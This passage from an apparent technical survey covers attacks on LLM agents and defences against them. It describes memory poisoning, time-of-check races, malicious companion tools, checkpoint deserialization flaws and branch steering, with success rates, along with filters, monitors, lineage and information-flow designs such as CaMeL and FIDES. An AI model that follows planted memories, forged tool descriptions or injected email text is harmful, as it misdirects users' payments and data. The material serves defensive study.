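The colleague may really have changed address. A genuine entry and a forged one could then differ only in the address, and nothing in the text would show which address is right. The same is true of the landlord's new account number and a preference for a payment service. Pulipaka and colleagues found that planted memories worked best when they resembled useful context for the task, because the agent could follow them while still appearing to do what the user wanted.

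The agent's actions don't settle the question either. In related work that Leong cites, a detector looked for a memory read followed by an outgoing email. It wrongly flagged 24.7% to 57.6% of honest runs across 13 models, because honest runs often use the memory as intended, to look up a saved address and then email it.

### Filtering what the agent saves and recalls

A filter can still catch entries that contain something unusual, such as a rule to copy an outsider on every email, but its position matters. Leong tested six defences on nine open-weight models that all stored the false rule. Two filters checked only the user's request and had no effect, because the rule arrived in a document. Two more checked the retrieved documents, but one used a classifier built from 60 examples and the other a very small language model, and neither ever flagged the false rule.

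Larger judges did much better. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each flagged the false document in all 50 trials and flagged none of the 50 honest documents. Every trial used the same false document, and the judges weren't part of a running agent, so the result shows only that a strong model can recognise this particular attack. Using such a judge adds a call to an expensive model for each document.

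Instructions not to save anything from outside content can also help. Pulipaka and colleagues used an automated search to improve such instructions. For attack goals that concern the assistant's conversation, the rate at which planted memories were stored fell from 99.8% to 1.2% on GPT-5.5 and from 95.0% to 6.2% on Kimi K2.6. When the attacker optimized the planted text against the new instructions, the rates rose to 15.2% and 64.6%. The models still saved memories reliably when the user directly asked them to, so the instructions interfered little with that kind of use. They would interfere more for a user who expects the agent to remember a fact from the landlord's email.

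In AM-Sentry, Torres and colleagues use a saving policy with three levels of strictness to decide what enters memory, and an optional screen to remove suspicious entries when the agent retrieves them. They report that AM-Sentry greatly reduces GhostWriter's success while making the agent only slightly less useful.

Another of Leong's filters checks each memory entry when the agent retrieves it, and removes forwarding rules and any email address that the user hasn't mentioned in the current message. It cut attack success from 100% to zero on three open-weight models, though an attacker could probably evade it by encoding the address. As designed, it would also remove the landlord's genuine address when the user asks the agent to "email my landlord", which defeats much of the purpose of saving it.

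### Separating or removing memory

Xu and colleagues tried storing the developer's rules and the user's preferences separately. This did little on its own, but adding an instruction that the developer's rules always take priority often helped. The table shows how often the agent still used the risky tool.

| Framework and model | One memory | Separated | Separated, with priority rule |
|---|---|---|---|
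| LangChain, GPT-5 mini | 100% | 88.9% | 8.3% |
| LangChain, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97.2% | 50.0% | 2.8% |
| LangChain, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 100% | 63.9% |
| LlamaIndex, GPT-5 mini | 97.2% | 94.4% | 5.6% |
| LlamaIndex, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 94.4% | 58.3% |
| LlamaIndex, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 100% | 100% |

According to the paper's introduction, violations stayed above 85% in more than half of the cases despite the defence, but this describes the version without the priority rule. With the rule, only one of the six rates is above 85%. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate was 2.8% on one framework and 58.3% on the other, so a developer can't rely on a result for the same model in different software. The defence also protects only where the developer has written a rule. No rule specifies the landlord's account number, so a false number would remain an ordinary user fact and nothing would overrule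 it.

Leong's strongest defence, removing the tool that reads stored entries, cut attack success to zero on eight of the nine open-weight models. The defence fails if the agent can find the original document again. Mistral Large 3 did so in a separate test and sent the attacker the email in 39 of 40 runs. Removing document search as well prevented this in tests on two OpenAI models. However, the agent then has neither its memory nor its reference material, and Leong didn't measure how well it would do on tasks that need them.

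### Lineage and expiry

The text of an entry may not reveal that it was forged, so a defence can record where the entry came from. MemLineage, a 2026 system that Leong describes briefly, attaches a cryptographic record of origin to each entry and tracks which entries the agent derived from others. It reduced attack success to zero in a deterministic test of the mechanism, but it is not yet known whether it would withstand an adaptive attack.

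In the rent example, the new account number would carry a record that it came from an email, and the agent could ask the user before paying. Lineage would also help with clean-up. Four of Leong's models saved the planted material under more than one name in nearly every undefended run, so deleting one entry could leave the attacker's address in another. With lineage, the user could delete the forged account number and every payment record that depends on it.

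Lineage can't show whether the landlord's email is true, because a genuine change of account would have the same kind of origin. Its main drawback is therefore likely to be interruptions. If the agent asks the user about every fact that came from outside, the user may start approving them without checking.

Expiry limits the damage without requiring a judgment about whether an entry is genuine. In the earlier calculation, an entry that lasted long enough for only one rent payment would have a 15% chance of causing a loss, compared with 49% over a year. The user would have to repeat genuine preferences every month. Waiting for newer memories to crowd out the planted one is less reliable, since Tian and colleagues' message still appeared for more than a third of the first 50 queries. An expiry date also has to cover whatever the agent derives from the entry. Otherwise, after the entry expires,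 the agent could still copy the forged account number from its own record of the last payment.

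## Tampering with files, tools and saved state between steps

Besides the text in its context, an agent relies on files on disk, external records such as a bank's list of payees, the tools installed alongside the ones it needs, and the saved copy of a paused run. If an attacker changes one of these after the agent has looked at it, the context still accurately records what the agent saw but no longer matches the current state.

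### Checking first and acting later

Suppose the bank's transfer tool takes a payee's name instead of an account number. The agent looks up the landlord, sees the right account and decides to pay. While the model is writing the transfer call, an intruder with access to the user's online banking account replaces the account number stored under the landlord's name with their own. The bank then looks up the name again and sends the rent to the intruder, even though the agent's calls, their order and their arguments were all correct.

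Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) flaw. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Atomicity for Agents*, define it by comparing what an action refers to at two moments:

s_c ≠ s_u and Bind(a, s_c) ≠ Bind(a, s_u)

Here s_c is the state of the world when the agent checks it, s_u is the state when the action takes effect, and Bind(a, s) is the element or value that action a refers to in state s. In the example, "pay the landlord" refers to one account at the check and another at the transfer. If the agent had passed the account number instead, as in the original rent payment, changing the payee record would have had no effect.

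This definition doesn't cover every case that Jiang and colleagues test. If a user wants a ticket for at most $600 and the price rises to $700 just before the agent clicks "buy", the click still reaches the intended button, but the price is now over the user's limit. A broader test is whether the condition that justified an action still holds when the action takes effect.

Ordinary software has had this problem for decades. A program might check who owns a file and then open it by name, and an attacker can put another file under that name between the two steps. Operating systems let a program avoid this by opening the file once and keeping a direct reference to it, or by combining the check and the action in one atomic operation, which other programs can't interrupt.

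An agent rarely has either option. Its check and action are separate calls, often to separate services, and the model must read the first result before writing the second call. Jiang and colleagues point out that browsers have no standard way for an outside program to freeze a page while it decides what to do. Developers can't easily combine risky pairs of calls in advance either, because the agent makes a new plan for each request.

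The model's reasoning time also lengthens the gap between an agent's screenshot and its click. Xu (2026), in *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents*, measured this gap on ten desktop tasks using Claude Opus 4.6. It averaged 6.51 seconds, and the longest was 13.23 seconds. Drawing a new window takes tens of milliseconds, so an attacker doesn't need precise timing.

Coding agents can have a similar race with files. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) describes a flaw in Claude Code, since fixed, that let code from an untrusted project run before the user had said whether to trust the project.

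### How common the gap is

Lilienthal and Hong introduced TOCTOU-Bench in *Mind the Gap* (August 2025). They selected the 66 of AgentDojo's 97 user tasks that need at least two tool calls and read each task's reference sequence of calls by hand. They labelled a task vulnerable if one call read something and a later call assumed it hadn't changed, and 56 of the 66 tasks met this criterion.

The label marks an opportunity for an attack, not a successful one. Nearly any useful task qualifies, since an agent has to read something before acting on it. The effect of a change between those two steps varies widely. For example, their system flags listing the channels in Slack and then posting a message in one of them, where a change in between would usually do little harm.

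Lilienthal and Hong tested three countermeasures, all with GPT-4o. One of them, prompt rewriting, uses a model to rephrase the user's request before planning, so that "check whether the file exists, then open it" becomes a request to open the file only if it exists at that moment. This reduced the number of vulnerable plans from 55 to 53, a difference that could easily be chance variation between runs. Rewording a request also can't add an operation that the tools lack. If a bank's tools include no "pay only if the record is unchanged" call, the agent still has to check the record first and pay afterwards.

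### The monitor as a small automaton

The next countermeasure monitors the sequence of tool calls. GPT-4o reads the tool descriptions and labels each ordered pair of tools that could form a risky check-then-use sequence, typically a read followed by a write to the same resource. Software then encodes these pairs as a finite-state automaton, which is always in one of a few states and changes state according to the next call.

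For the rent agent, one risky pair is the payee lookup followed by the transfer. Each cell below gives the automaton's next state:

| Current state | Next call: look up payee | Next call: transfer | Any other call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing read | Payee read | Nothing read | Nothing read |
| Payee read | Payee read | Violation | Payee read |

The automaton starts in "nothing read" and stays there while the agent searches the mailbox. The payee lookup moves it to "payee read". When the agent proposes the transfer, the automaton reaches "violation", so the monitor stops the call before it runs and alerts the user.

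But this is the normal rent payment. The order policy described earlier requires a payee lookup before every transfer, and this monitor flags that sequence. It would allow a transfer with no lookup. The monitor can therefore show where a gap exists, but stopping the call is a poor response to a legitimate run.

In the experiments, the monitor detected only 25% of vulnerable cases on AgentDojo's reference sequences and 14% on the plans the agent actually made. Lilienthal and Hong attribute the low rates to the monitor's reliance on tool descriptions, whereas they also considered the user's request when labelling tasks by hand.

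False alarms seem to have been rare. The paper reports an area under the curve (AUC), a measure of how well a detector separates two groups, of 0.62 and 0.57, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. For a detector that gives only yes or no, the AUC is

(detection rate + 1 − false-alarm rate) / 2

With no false alarms, the two detection rates would give 0.625 and 0.57, almost exactly the reported values. This is weak evidence, though, because only about ten tasks were safe to begin with.

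### What fusing two tools does

The third countermeasure replaces a risky pair of tool calls with one fused tool that makes both calls without returning to the model in between. In the combined test of all three countermeasures, this cut the average gap between the two calls from 1.77 to 0.08 seconds, or by about 95%.

The fused call isn't atomic in the operating-system sense, because another program can still act during the remaining 0.08 seconds. The published logs also show a more serious problem. In one run, the agent lists the Slack channels, reads their messages and writes a reply. The software substitutes a fused tool only when the agent proposes to send the reply. This tool lists the channels again and then sends the reply. The agent chose both the channel and the wording from the earlier reads, and the log shows no comparison between the new list and the old one. The 0.08 seconds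 is therefore the time since a read that the decision didn't depend on.

For the rent payment, a useful fused tool would look up the landlord's account, compare it with the account the agent had approved, and transfer the money only if they matched. Ideally the bank would do this inside one database transaction, so that no one could change the record halfway through.

Lilienthal and Hong report that the share of executed trajectories containing vulnerabilities fell from 12% to 8% with all three countermeasures in place. This reduction is hard to interpret because the paper doesn't explain how the share could start at 12% when 56 of the 66 tasks, or 85%, are vulnerable. The 12% may count only the cases the monitor detected. That would be about eight of the 66 tasks, and a monitor with a 14% detection rate would find about eight among 55 vulnerable plans. If so, the fall to 8%, or about five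 tasks, could reflect fewer detections rather than fewer vulnerabilities.

### Pages that change while the agent thinks

Jiang and colleagues went further and made the state change during the run. Their attacker controls a website that the agent visits but can't alter the agent, and the site has to keep working for human visitors. They tested ten open-source browser agents on nine specially built pages and five real websites, with three kinds of change:

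- The layout changes, as when a subscription pop-up covers the button the agent is about to click.
- A value changes, such as a price, a stock level or the current bid in an auction.
- Something expires, such as a one-time password.

All ten agents failed every case in which a value changed or something expired. Seven also failed every layout case. The other three, Agent-E, WebVoyager and Browser-Use, resisted the layout changes because they select a page element by its identity instead of clicking at a screen position. This is similar to keeping a direct reference to a file, and it doesn't protect an agent when the price beside the correct button has changed.

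Some of these failures are less worrying than others. An agent counts as vulnerable if it reports Apple's share price a few seconds late or is too slow to enter a password before it expires. Buying a $700 ticket when the limit is $600 is more clearly harmful.

Jiang and colleagues' defence records changes to the page while the model is thinking and checks them immediately before the agent acts. If anything relevant has changed, it cancels the action and alerts the user. On OpenAI's sample agent, attacks worked in all 14 cases without the defence and in none with it, with ten runs per case. Warning the model in its instructions that pages may change had no effect.

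About 0.13 seconds remain between the last check and the action. If this gap lasts w seconds and the model's thinking time is equally likely to be anything from a to b seconds, a single well-timed change succeeds with probability at most w/(b − a). For thinking times of 10 to 15 seconds, that is 0.13/5, or 2.6%. The attack worked only twice in one test of 1,000 attempts and three times in another, so the formula overestimates the risk here. A badly timed attempt may also alert the user, which makes further attempts riskier for the attacker.

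The defence's main drawback is probably that it can interrupt ordinary browsing. Advertisements and live updates constantly change many sites, and Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that harmless changes can stop the agent. They measured the added delay, under 0.05 seconds per step, but not how often these interruptions would occur.

A check must also cover the part of the system that the attacker changes. Xu's attacker already runs a program on the user's desktop, which is a much stronger position than controlling a website. In one attack, a hidden window appears over the intended button after the agent takes its screenshot. Xu placed the window where Claude tends to click, which is why it caught every click by Claude Opus 4.6, 57.8% of those by GPT-4o and none by Qwen3.6-plus. Comparing the screen with the earlier screenshot just before acting stopped all 180 attacks on Claude that visibly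 changed the screen.

The same comparison stopped only one of 45 attacks that added an invisible layer to a web page, and that one by chance. The layer sends the user's order to the attacker without changing any pixels. Monitoring the page's structure, as Jiang and colleagues do, might catch the layer but would miss a window belonging to another program. An agent that controls a whole desktop therefore probably needs both kinds of check.

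### Tools that attach themselves to other tools

A run's environment also includes its tools, which developers often install in bundles. As *SPA* pointed out, a false tool description can mislead the planner that chooses among them. *Les Dissonances*, a study by Li, Cui and colleagues presented at the NDSS security conference in February 2026, examines what happens when a malicious tool uses its description to attach itself to a legitimate one.

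The attacker describes the malicious tool as doing a small job that the legitimate tool seems to need. Suppose the attacker gives the rent agent a tool described as converting account numbers into the bank's preferred format. The agent calls it just before the transfer and passes it the landlord's number. The tool can send that number to the attacker, which the paper calls harvesting, or return a different number, which it calls polluting. A tool described as validating results can do the same after the legitimate tool runs. In one demonstration, a supposed validator of financial data raises every share price by 10%.

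Both tools look helpful, so there is no obvious reason for the model to refuse them. In another demonstration, a tool is described as converting company names into stock-market symbols. The model uses it even though it could supply the symbols itself, because models tend to rely on outside information over what they learned in training. Inspecting the tool at installation may not reveal the attack, since some frameworks let a tool fetch its description from a remote server when it starts.

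To measure how widely this works, Li and colleagues built a scanner called Chord. For each legitimate tool, it uses GPT-4o to write a malicious companion, gives a test agent both tools and runs five different tasks. If the companion rarely gets called, the scanner rewrites its description and tries again. The researchers collected 281 tools for LangChain and LlamaIndex between October 2024 and March 2025, and tested the 66 that they could set up easily and without a paid account:

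| Result | Tools affected, out of 66 |
|---|---|
| Malicious tool called before the legitimate one | 47 |
| Malicious tool called after the legitimate one | 35 |
| Called in either position | 50 (about 75%) |
| Data harvested | 48 |
| Data polluted | 45 |

Li and colleagues describe the 50 tools as vulnerable, meaning that someone could write a companion that the agent would call alongside them. The tools themselves may contain no bug that their developers could fix, and the result doesn't show that malicious companions are common. The threshold is also low. One success in five tasks is enough, so a companion with only a 20% chance per task would reach it 67% of the time (1 − 0.8^5). Most cases weren't that marginal, however. For tools hijacked by a companion called before them, the median success rate was 100% on both frameworks.

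Success rates varied by model. GPT-4o called the LangChain companions before the legitimate tool 75.2% of the time, compared with 57.9% for the open-weight GPT-OSS 120B and 25.9% for Llama 4 Scout. Li and colleagues suggest that better reasoning makes a model more susceptible because it can work out how the tools fit together. Llama 4 Scout, the weakest model, also made many malformed calls, so its low rate may reflect incompetence rather than resistance. None of the three is a current leading model.

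Four existing defences made little difference on a sample of ten tools. Agents called companions before the legitimate tool 78% of the time without a defence and between 60% and 77% of the time with one. These defences look for commands hidden in tool results, tools irrelevant to the task, or unnecessary data in arguments. A formatting tool that receives an account number and returns a different one triggers none of these checks. Comparing the number in the transfer with the number from the payee lookup would expose the change, but only if software outside the model does the comparing.

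### Saved state that runs code when it loads

A long run may pause for hours while it waits for a person's approval, or crash and need to resume later. Frameworks therefore save checkpoints, which can contain the conversation, the plan and the next step. An attacker who can edit a checkpoint can mark an unapproved payment as approved or replace an account number, and the agent will treat the edited checkpoint as its own history.

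Loading a checkpoint can also give an attacker control of the computer without involving the model. To save a run, the software converts objects in memory into bytes. Simple formats store only plain values such as numbers, text and lists, while richer formats also record each object's type so that the software can rebuild it later. Rebuilding an object means calling a function, and the saved data specifies which function to call and with what inputs. If the loader accepts any function on the computer, whoever writes the data can choose one that runs their commands.

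LangGraph's maintainers have disclosed three flaws of this kind. OSV's *GHSA-wwqv-p2pp-99h5* (2025), a copy of their November 2025 advisory, describes one. The software normally saved checkpoints in one format but fell back to a less safe one when it met text it couldn't encode. An attacker who got suitable data into a checkpoint could run code when the application loaded it. The attacker didn't need access to the database, because the application would save the data for them. INCIBE, Spain's cybersecurity institute, lists the severity as 7.4 out of 10. Version 3.0.0 of the checkpoint library restricted loading to approved object types and stopped saving in the unsafe format.

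The other two flaws do require an attacker who can change stored checkpoints. GCVE's *GHSA-G48C-2WQR-H844* (2026) describes one that affected msgpack, LangGraph's usual format. GitLab rates it 6.8 and lists LangGraph 1.0.10 as the fix. The other, disclosed in June 2026, again involved rebuilding objects from the JSON format. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-48775* (2026), it affected versions up to 4.1.0, so the earlier repair hadn't removed every unsafe path.

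GitLab's *CVE-2026-48775* (2026) calls the June flaw a defence-in-depth issue, meaning it matters mainly once another protection has failed. That is fair, since an intruder who can rewrite the database has already done serious damage. But the flaw would let the intruder move from the database to the server that loads the checkpoint, which may hold credentials that the database doesn't, such as the key to the user's bank account.

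### Loading a checkpoint safely

The most direct way to prevent code execution is to save data in a format that can store only plain values, or a short approved list of object types. This stops saved data from determining which function runs, but it doesn't detect a forged account number, because that is also a valid plain value.

An integrity tag can detect that kind of change. When the software saves a checkpoint, it uses a secret key to compute a short code from the contents:

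tag = MAC(key, run number, step number, saved state)

Software can protect a saved checkpoint with a message authentication code (MAC), computed from the checkpoint, the run number and a secret key. When it loads the checkpoint, it computes the MAC again and refuses the checkpoint if the two MACs differ. An intruder in the database can't produce a valid MAC without the key, so the key has to be stored outside the database. Including the run number prevents the intruder from substituting a checkpoint from another user's run.

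A tag shows only that the software saved the data, not that the data was safe or true. It wouldn't have stopped the November 2025 attack, because the application would have tagged the attacker's data itself. A tag also doesn't stop an intruder from restoring an older, genuine checkpoint. If that checkpoint dates from just before the rent payment, the agent may pay again. To prevent this, the software needs a separate record of the latest step, stored where the intruder can't change it.

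A checkpoint can be out of date even if no one has tampered with it. A pause turns a gap of a few seconds into one of hours or days, and the landlord's account, the user's balance or the agent's permission to pay may change in that time. Before resuming, the software should read all three again and check with the bank whether the transfer has already gone through. If the landlord's account no longer matches the one a person approved, the software should request approval again.

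## Fixing the control flow before untrusted data is read

If a planner fixes the whole sequence of actions from the user's request alone, data that the agent reads later can supply values but can't add actions. In Triedman and colleagues' hijack, a false error led the orchestrator to call an agent that could run code. If the sequence had been fixed without such a call, the error would only have misinformed the user about the file.

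The protection starts once the plan exists, so it doesn't cover hostile text that the user pastes into the request or false tool descriptions that the planner reads while planning.

### From two models to one program

The programmer Simon Willison proposed the dual-model pattern in 2023. A privileged model receives the user's request and can call tools, but it never reads untrusted content. That content goes to a quarantined model, which has no tools. When the task requires the amount in the landlord's email, the privileged model calls the quarantined model to extract it, and ordinary software stores the result under a name such as AMOUNT. The privileged model can pass AMOUNT to the transfer tool, and the software substitutes the real value only when it makes the call. An instruction hidden in the value therefore never reaches the model that chooses the actions.

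Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, argue that general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees with current models, and that developers should accept narrower agents in return for security. They describe six patterns. Besides Willison's, four limit how far tool results can influence the agent:

- Action selector: the model picks from a fixed list of actions and never receives their results. A rent agent of this kind could pay a standing amount but couldn't read a new one from an email.
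- Plan-then-execute: the model commits to a list of tool calls before it reads anything, and fills in the arguments as results arrive.
- Map-reduce: a separate model without tools reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no, so one hostile invoice can't affect how the agent treats the others.
- Code-then-execute: the model writes a program that can call tools and can pass untrusted text to quarantined models.

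The sixth pattern removes the user's prompt from the context before the model writes its reply, which helps against hostile text in the prompt.

A fixed list of tools isn't enough, because untrusted data can still influence the arguments the agent passes to them. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a file assistant that commits to using only a search command and a move command. Hostile text in a file could lead it to search for private documents and move them to a public drive.

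### CaMeL on the rent payment

CaMeL (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) is a code-then-execute system that also controls arguments. Besides its two models, it has an interpreter, which is ordinary software that runs the program and records where each value came from.

Suppose the user asks the agent to pay this month's rent unless the landlord has waived it, and to pass on any other news in the landlord's email. The privileged model might write a program like this one, in which `ask_reader` sends text to the quarantined model and the note at the end of each line gives the label of the new variable:

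```
1  email  = search_mail("landlord", latest=True)           # untrusted
2  amount = ask_reader(email, "rent due", number)          # untrusted
3  waived = ask_reader(email, "rent waived", yes_or_no)    # untrusted
4  payee  = find_payee("landlord")                         # trusted
5  if waived: result = "No rent due"                       # trusted
6  else:      result = transfer(payee, amount)             # untrusted
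7  news   = ask_reader(email, "other news", text)          # untrusted
8  tell_user(result, news)
```

The run then goes as follows:

1. The privileged model writes all eight lines before any software opens the mailbox.
2. The interpreter runs line 1 and labels the email untrusted, because outsiders can write to the mailbox.
3. On lines 2, 3 and 7, the quarantined model answers in the form the program requires, and each answer inherits the email's label.
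4. Line 4 produces a trusted value, because the account number comes from the bank's own records.
5. Before the transfer on line 6, the interpreter applies a policy to the labels. A sensible policy might require a trusted payee but let the email supply the amount. If a value fails the check, the interpreter blocks the call or asks the user to approve it.

A forged email with a new account number now has no effect, because line 4 gets the account from the bank. If the privileged model had written a program that took the account number from the email, the number would have carried the untrusted label and the policy would have stopped the transfer.

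*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) summarizes CaMeL's results on AgentDojo with OpenAI's o3, a model from 2025. Under attack, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and none of the attacks it is designed to stop succeeded. It used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as the undefended agent, so it would cost nearly three times as much to run.

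Narisetty and colleagues, who work for a security company, warn that results like these come from a fixed set of attacks, and that filters with similarly good scores later failed against adaptive attacks. The warning applies to only part of CaMeL. An attack can't add another call to the rent program, however it is worded, because no model that reads the email can edit the program. But a fixed benchmark is a weak test of whether the labels and policies are right.

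### How labels combine and what they promise

CaMeL's labels come from information-flow control, a branch of computer security dating from the 1970s. Every piece of data has a label, and a value computed from several pieces gets their combined label, or join (⊔). *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) uses two kinds of label.

An integrity label is either T (trusted) or U (untrusted), and T ⊔ U = U, so one untrusted ingredient makes the result untrusted. A confidentiality label can list the people who may read the data, and the join keeps only those on both lists:

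{A, B, C} ⊔ {B, C, D} = {B, C}

If the user and the landlord may both read an email but only the user may read a bank statement, a summary of the two is labeled as readable only by the user. A policy could use this label to stop the agent from sending the summary to the landlord.

Language models make labelling difficult because software can't reliably tell which parts of the input affected the output. The cautious solution is to give the output the join of the labels on everything the model read. An ordinary agent's context then becomes untrusted as soon as it opens its first email, and a policy that allows payments only from a trusted context would block every payment after that. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) explains that the dual-model pattern avoids this problem by keeping untrusted data out of the planner's context.

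The strongest promise such a system can make is noninterference. For secrets, it means that if two starting states d₁ and d₂ differ only in secret data, everything public is the same after the run:

d₁ =_L d₂ ⇒ run(d₁) =_L run(d₂)

Here =_L means "identical in all public data". The integrity version requires that changing untrusted data leave everything trusted unchanged. A useful rent agent can't fully meet this requirement, because the user wants the email to determine how much the agent pays.

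FIDES, the system that Costa and colleagues built, promises a weaker property, explicit secrecy. It replaces the whole run with g, the combined effect of one particular sequence of tool calls:

d₁ =_L d₂ ⇒ g(d₁) =_L g(d₂)

This rules out copying a secret into a public message, but an observer can still learn something from which sequence ran. Suppose line 3 also gave the quarantined model the user's bank statement, to look for refunds. A dishonest landlord could write an email that makes the model answer "waived" only if the user has more than $10,000 in savings. The landlord would then learn something about the user's savings from whether the rent arrived, even though no figure from the statement was sent out.

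*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) demonstrates the same kind of leak in a dual-model agent whose CaMeL-style labels track data flow but not control flow. According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL's designers found two side channels in their own system, one of which requires the attacker to trigger an error. Costa and colleagues accept the risk because full noninterference would roughly mean an agent could never write anything public after reading a secret.

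The result on line 5 has a related problem. Labels that track only values mark it as trusted because its text comes from the trusted program, even though the email determined whether the user would receive it.

Labels also have to be correct when they are first assigned. Narisetty and colleagues found that every system they reviewed under-specifies how to assign these initial labels. The usual assumption is that the user's own input is trustworthy, which fails if the user has pasted in a stranger's text. The deployed version of FIDES also treats data with no label as trusted. In the rent program, if an intruder had changed the bank's payee record, the wrong account would also be labeled trusted.

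### FIDES, RTBAS and f-secure

Unlike CaMeL, FIDES calls its planner before every step. If a tool returns data that would make the planner's context untrusted, software hides the data in a variable and gives the planner only the variable's name. The planner can pass the variable to another tool or query a quarantined model about its contents. It can also read the contents directly, but the planner's context then becomes untrusted and the policy may block later actions.

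The table shows the percentage of AgentDojo tasks completed with GPT-4o when no attack was present.

| Setting | Ordinary agent, no policy | Ordinary agent with policy | FIDES with policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office workspace | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |
| Average of the four | 84.3% | 41.9% | 50.0% |

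Costa and colleagues report that FIDES completes 8% more tasks than a basic planner (the last two columns), but its completion rate is 34 percentage points lower than that of an agent with no defence. They call the loss modest, but the small loss they measured, 6.3%, was for FIDES running on a stronger model, OpenAI's o1, with its policy checks turned off. With the checks on for both systems, o1 widened FIDES's lead over the basic planner to 16%, so stronger models do recover some of the lost tasks.

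Costa and colleagues counted 152 successful attacks against the undefended agent and none against FIDES with its policy. AgentDojo's count for FIDES was three. They reviewed such cases by hand and excluded those where the policy had blocked the call, where it permitted the action, or where the attack changed only the agent's text.

RTBAS (2025) is designed to avoid labelling everything as untrusted. It uses the model's attention scores, or a second model as a judge, to estimate which earlier text influenced a tool call, and gives the call only the labels of that text. In f-secure (2024), an isolated planner writes a structured plan from trusted data, and untrusted components carry it out and refine it.

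| System | Who decides the steps | How labels spread | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | A planner that writes the whole program first | The interpreter follows each value through the program | Branches and errors can leak information |
| FIDES | A planner that runs before each step, with untrusted data hidden | Software joins the labels of everything the model read | The order of calls can leak information |
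| RTBAS | An agent whose tool calls pass through a check | A model or attention scores estimate what mattered | A wrong estimate can hide an untrusted influence |
| f-secure | An isolated planner, with untrusted components refining its plan | Labels separate trusted from untrusted data | Untrusted data can influence the refined plan |

Narisetty and colleagues report that RTBAS reduces utility by about 2%, but they caution that the reductions reported for different systems aren't directly comparable. RTBAS also relies on a judge's guess about influence, and an attacker who misleads the judge might get a hostile instruction treated as harmless. There is a formal proof that f-secure's design resists compromise, but Costa and colleagues say its implementation still allows indirect flows to taint the plan.

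### What an attacker can still change

Even if CaMeL works perfectly, whoever writes the landlord's email can interfere with the rent program in three ways.

The first is through the values in permitted arguments. An email that gives the rent as $1,450 instead of $1,200 changes line 2, and the policy lets the email supply the amount. The extra $250 goes to the real landlord, so the attack benefits a dishonest landlord but not a stranger. A $1,300 limit in the policy would cap the loss at $100. Requiring the amount to come from a trusted source would prevent the loss, but the genuine amount also comes from the email, so the agent would have to ask the user every month.

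The attacker can also influence which branch the program takes. A false claim that the landlord has waived the rent makes the program run line 5, and the user falls into arrears. The privileged model wrote every line that runs, so the harm depends on what the program already allows. If the user had asked the agent to pay a new account whenever the landlord changed banks, one branch would try to pay a fraudster's account, and only the label on the account number would prevent the payment.

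Finally, the attacker can change what the agent tells the user. The attacker might write in the email that the user must call a number to confirm their bank details. Line 7 extracts this as news and line 8 passes it on to the user. The agent has made no wrong tool call, but the user may call the number and lose more than a month's rent.

Qu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity*, call part of this gap a failure of judgment integrity, which they define as

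J(q, d ⊕ δ) = J(q, d)

where J is the agent's decision, q the request, d the data and δ any added text that shouldn't affect the correct answer. For example, a paper's praise for itself shouldn't change the score a reviewing agent gives it. They rate CaMeL as fully protecting the choice of tools and the flow of data into arguments, but not judgment. Their definition still wouldn't cover the false waiver. A waiver would change the correct answer if it were true, so it isn't irrelevant text, and the agent has no way to know that it is false.

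### Agents that operate a screen

A program can call `find_payee` without knowing what the bank's records contain. But an agent that uses a mouse and keyboard has to react to whatever appears, such as a cookie notice covering the button it needs, so it normally looks at the screen before every action. This exposes the planner to everything on the page.

Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, had their planner write the whole program in advance anyway, without ever receiving a screenshot. The planner predicts the situations the agent may meet and writes a branch for each. When the program runs, a quarantined vision model describes the screen, another quarantined call checks the description against a prediction (such as "a cookie notice is visible"), and the interpreter takes the matching branch. These programs averaged 41.1 tool calls and 39.7 branches,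 compared with 4.9 and 3.7 for CaMeL's usual programs on AgentDojo. Roughly half of each plan consisted of fallbacks that a given run never used.

Foerster and colleagues say the design keeps up to 57% of a frontier model's performance on OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks in ordinary desktop applications. The figure is based on 109 tasks, apparently the ones that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed on its own. The design completed 62 of them when given five attempts at each. It completed 31, or 28%, on the first attempt, which is closer to what a user would experience.

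More branches also give an attacker more paths to choose from. Most web programs need a branch for cookie notices, so an advertisement that imitates a cookie notice can get the agent to click it and land on the attacker's site. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. They tried checking the page's underlying structure and asking a second model for confirmation, but their attacks got past both. They had left out CaMeL's policies because the same click action might open a tab or confirm a payment.

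*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues, October 2026) measured how often these attacks succeed, using its own benchmark, STEER-Bench, of 101 tasks ranging from bank transfers to changes in medical doses. Attacks succeeded 94.4% of the time against an ordinary agent and 89.5% against a dual-model agent with GPT-5 as its planner. Fixing the program in advance therefore made little difference to attacks designed to work within it. Both agents used the same small model to interpret the screen, so a stronger model might have done better.

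Their defence, COBRA, has the planner attach limits to every branch before the run, such as which sites the agent may contact and which values it may send. Software then checks the agent's network requests and tool calls against these limits, because their meaning is clear even when a click's is not. COBRA blocked all 199 attacks and kept 97% of the dual-model agent's performance on the benchmark's harmless tasks. However, an attack counts as successful only if the harmful action violates the limits in force at the time. The result therefore shows that COBRA enforces its limits reliably, but not that the planner always chooses the right ones.

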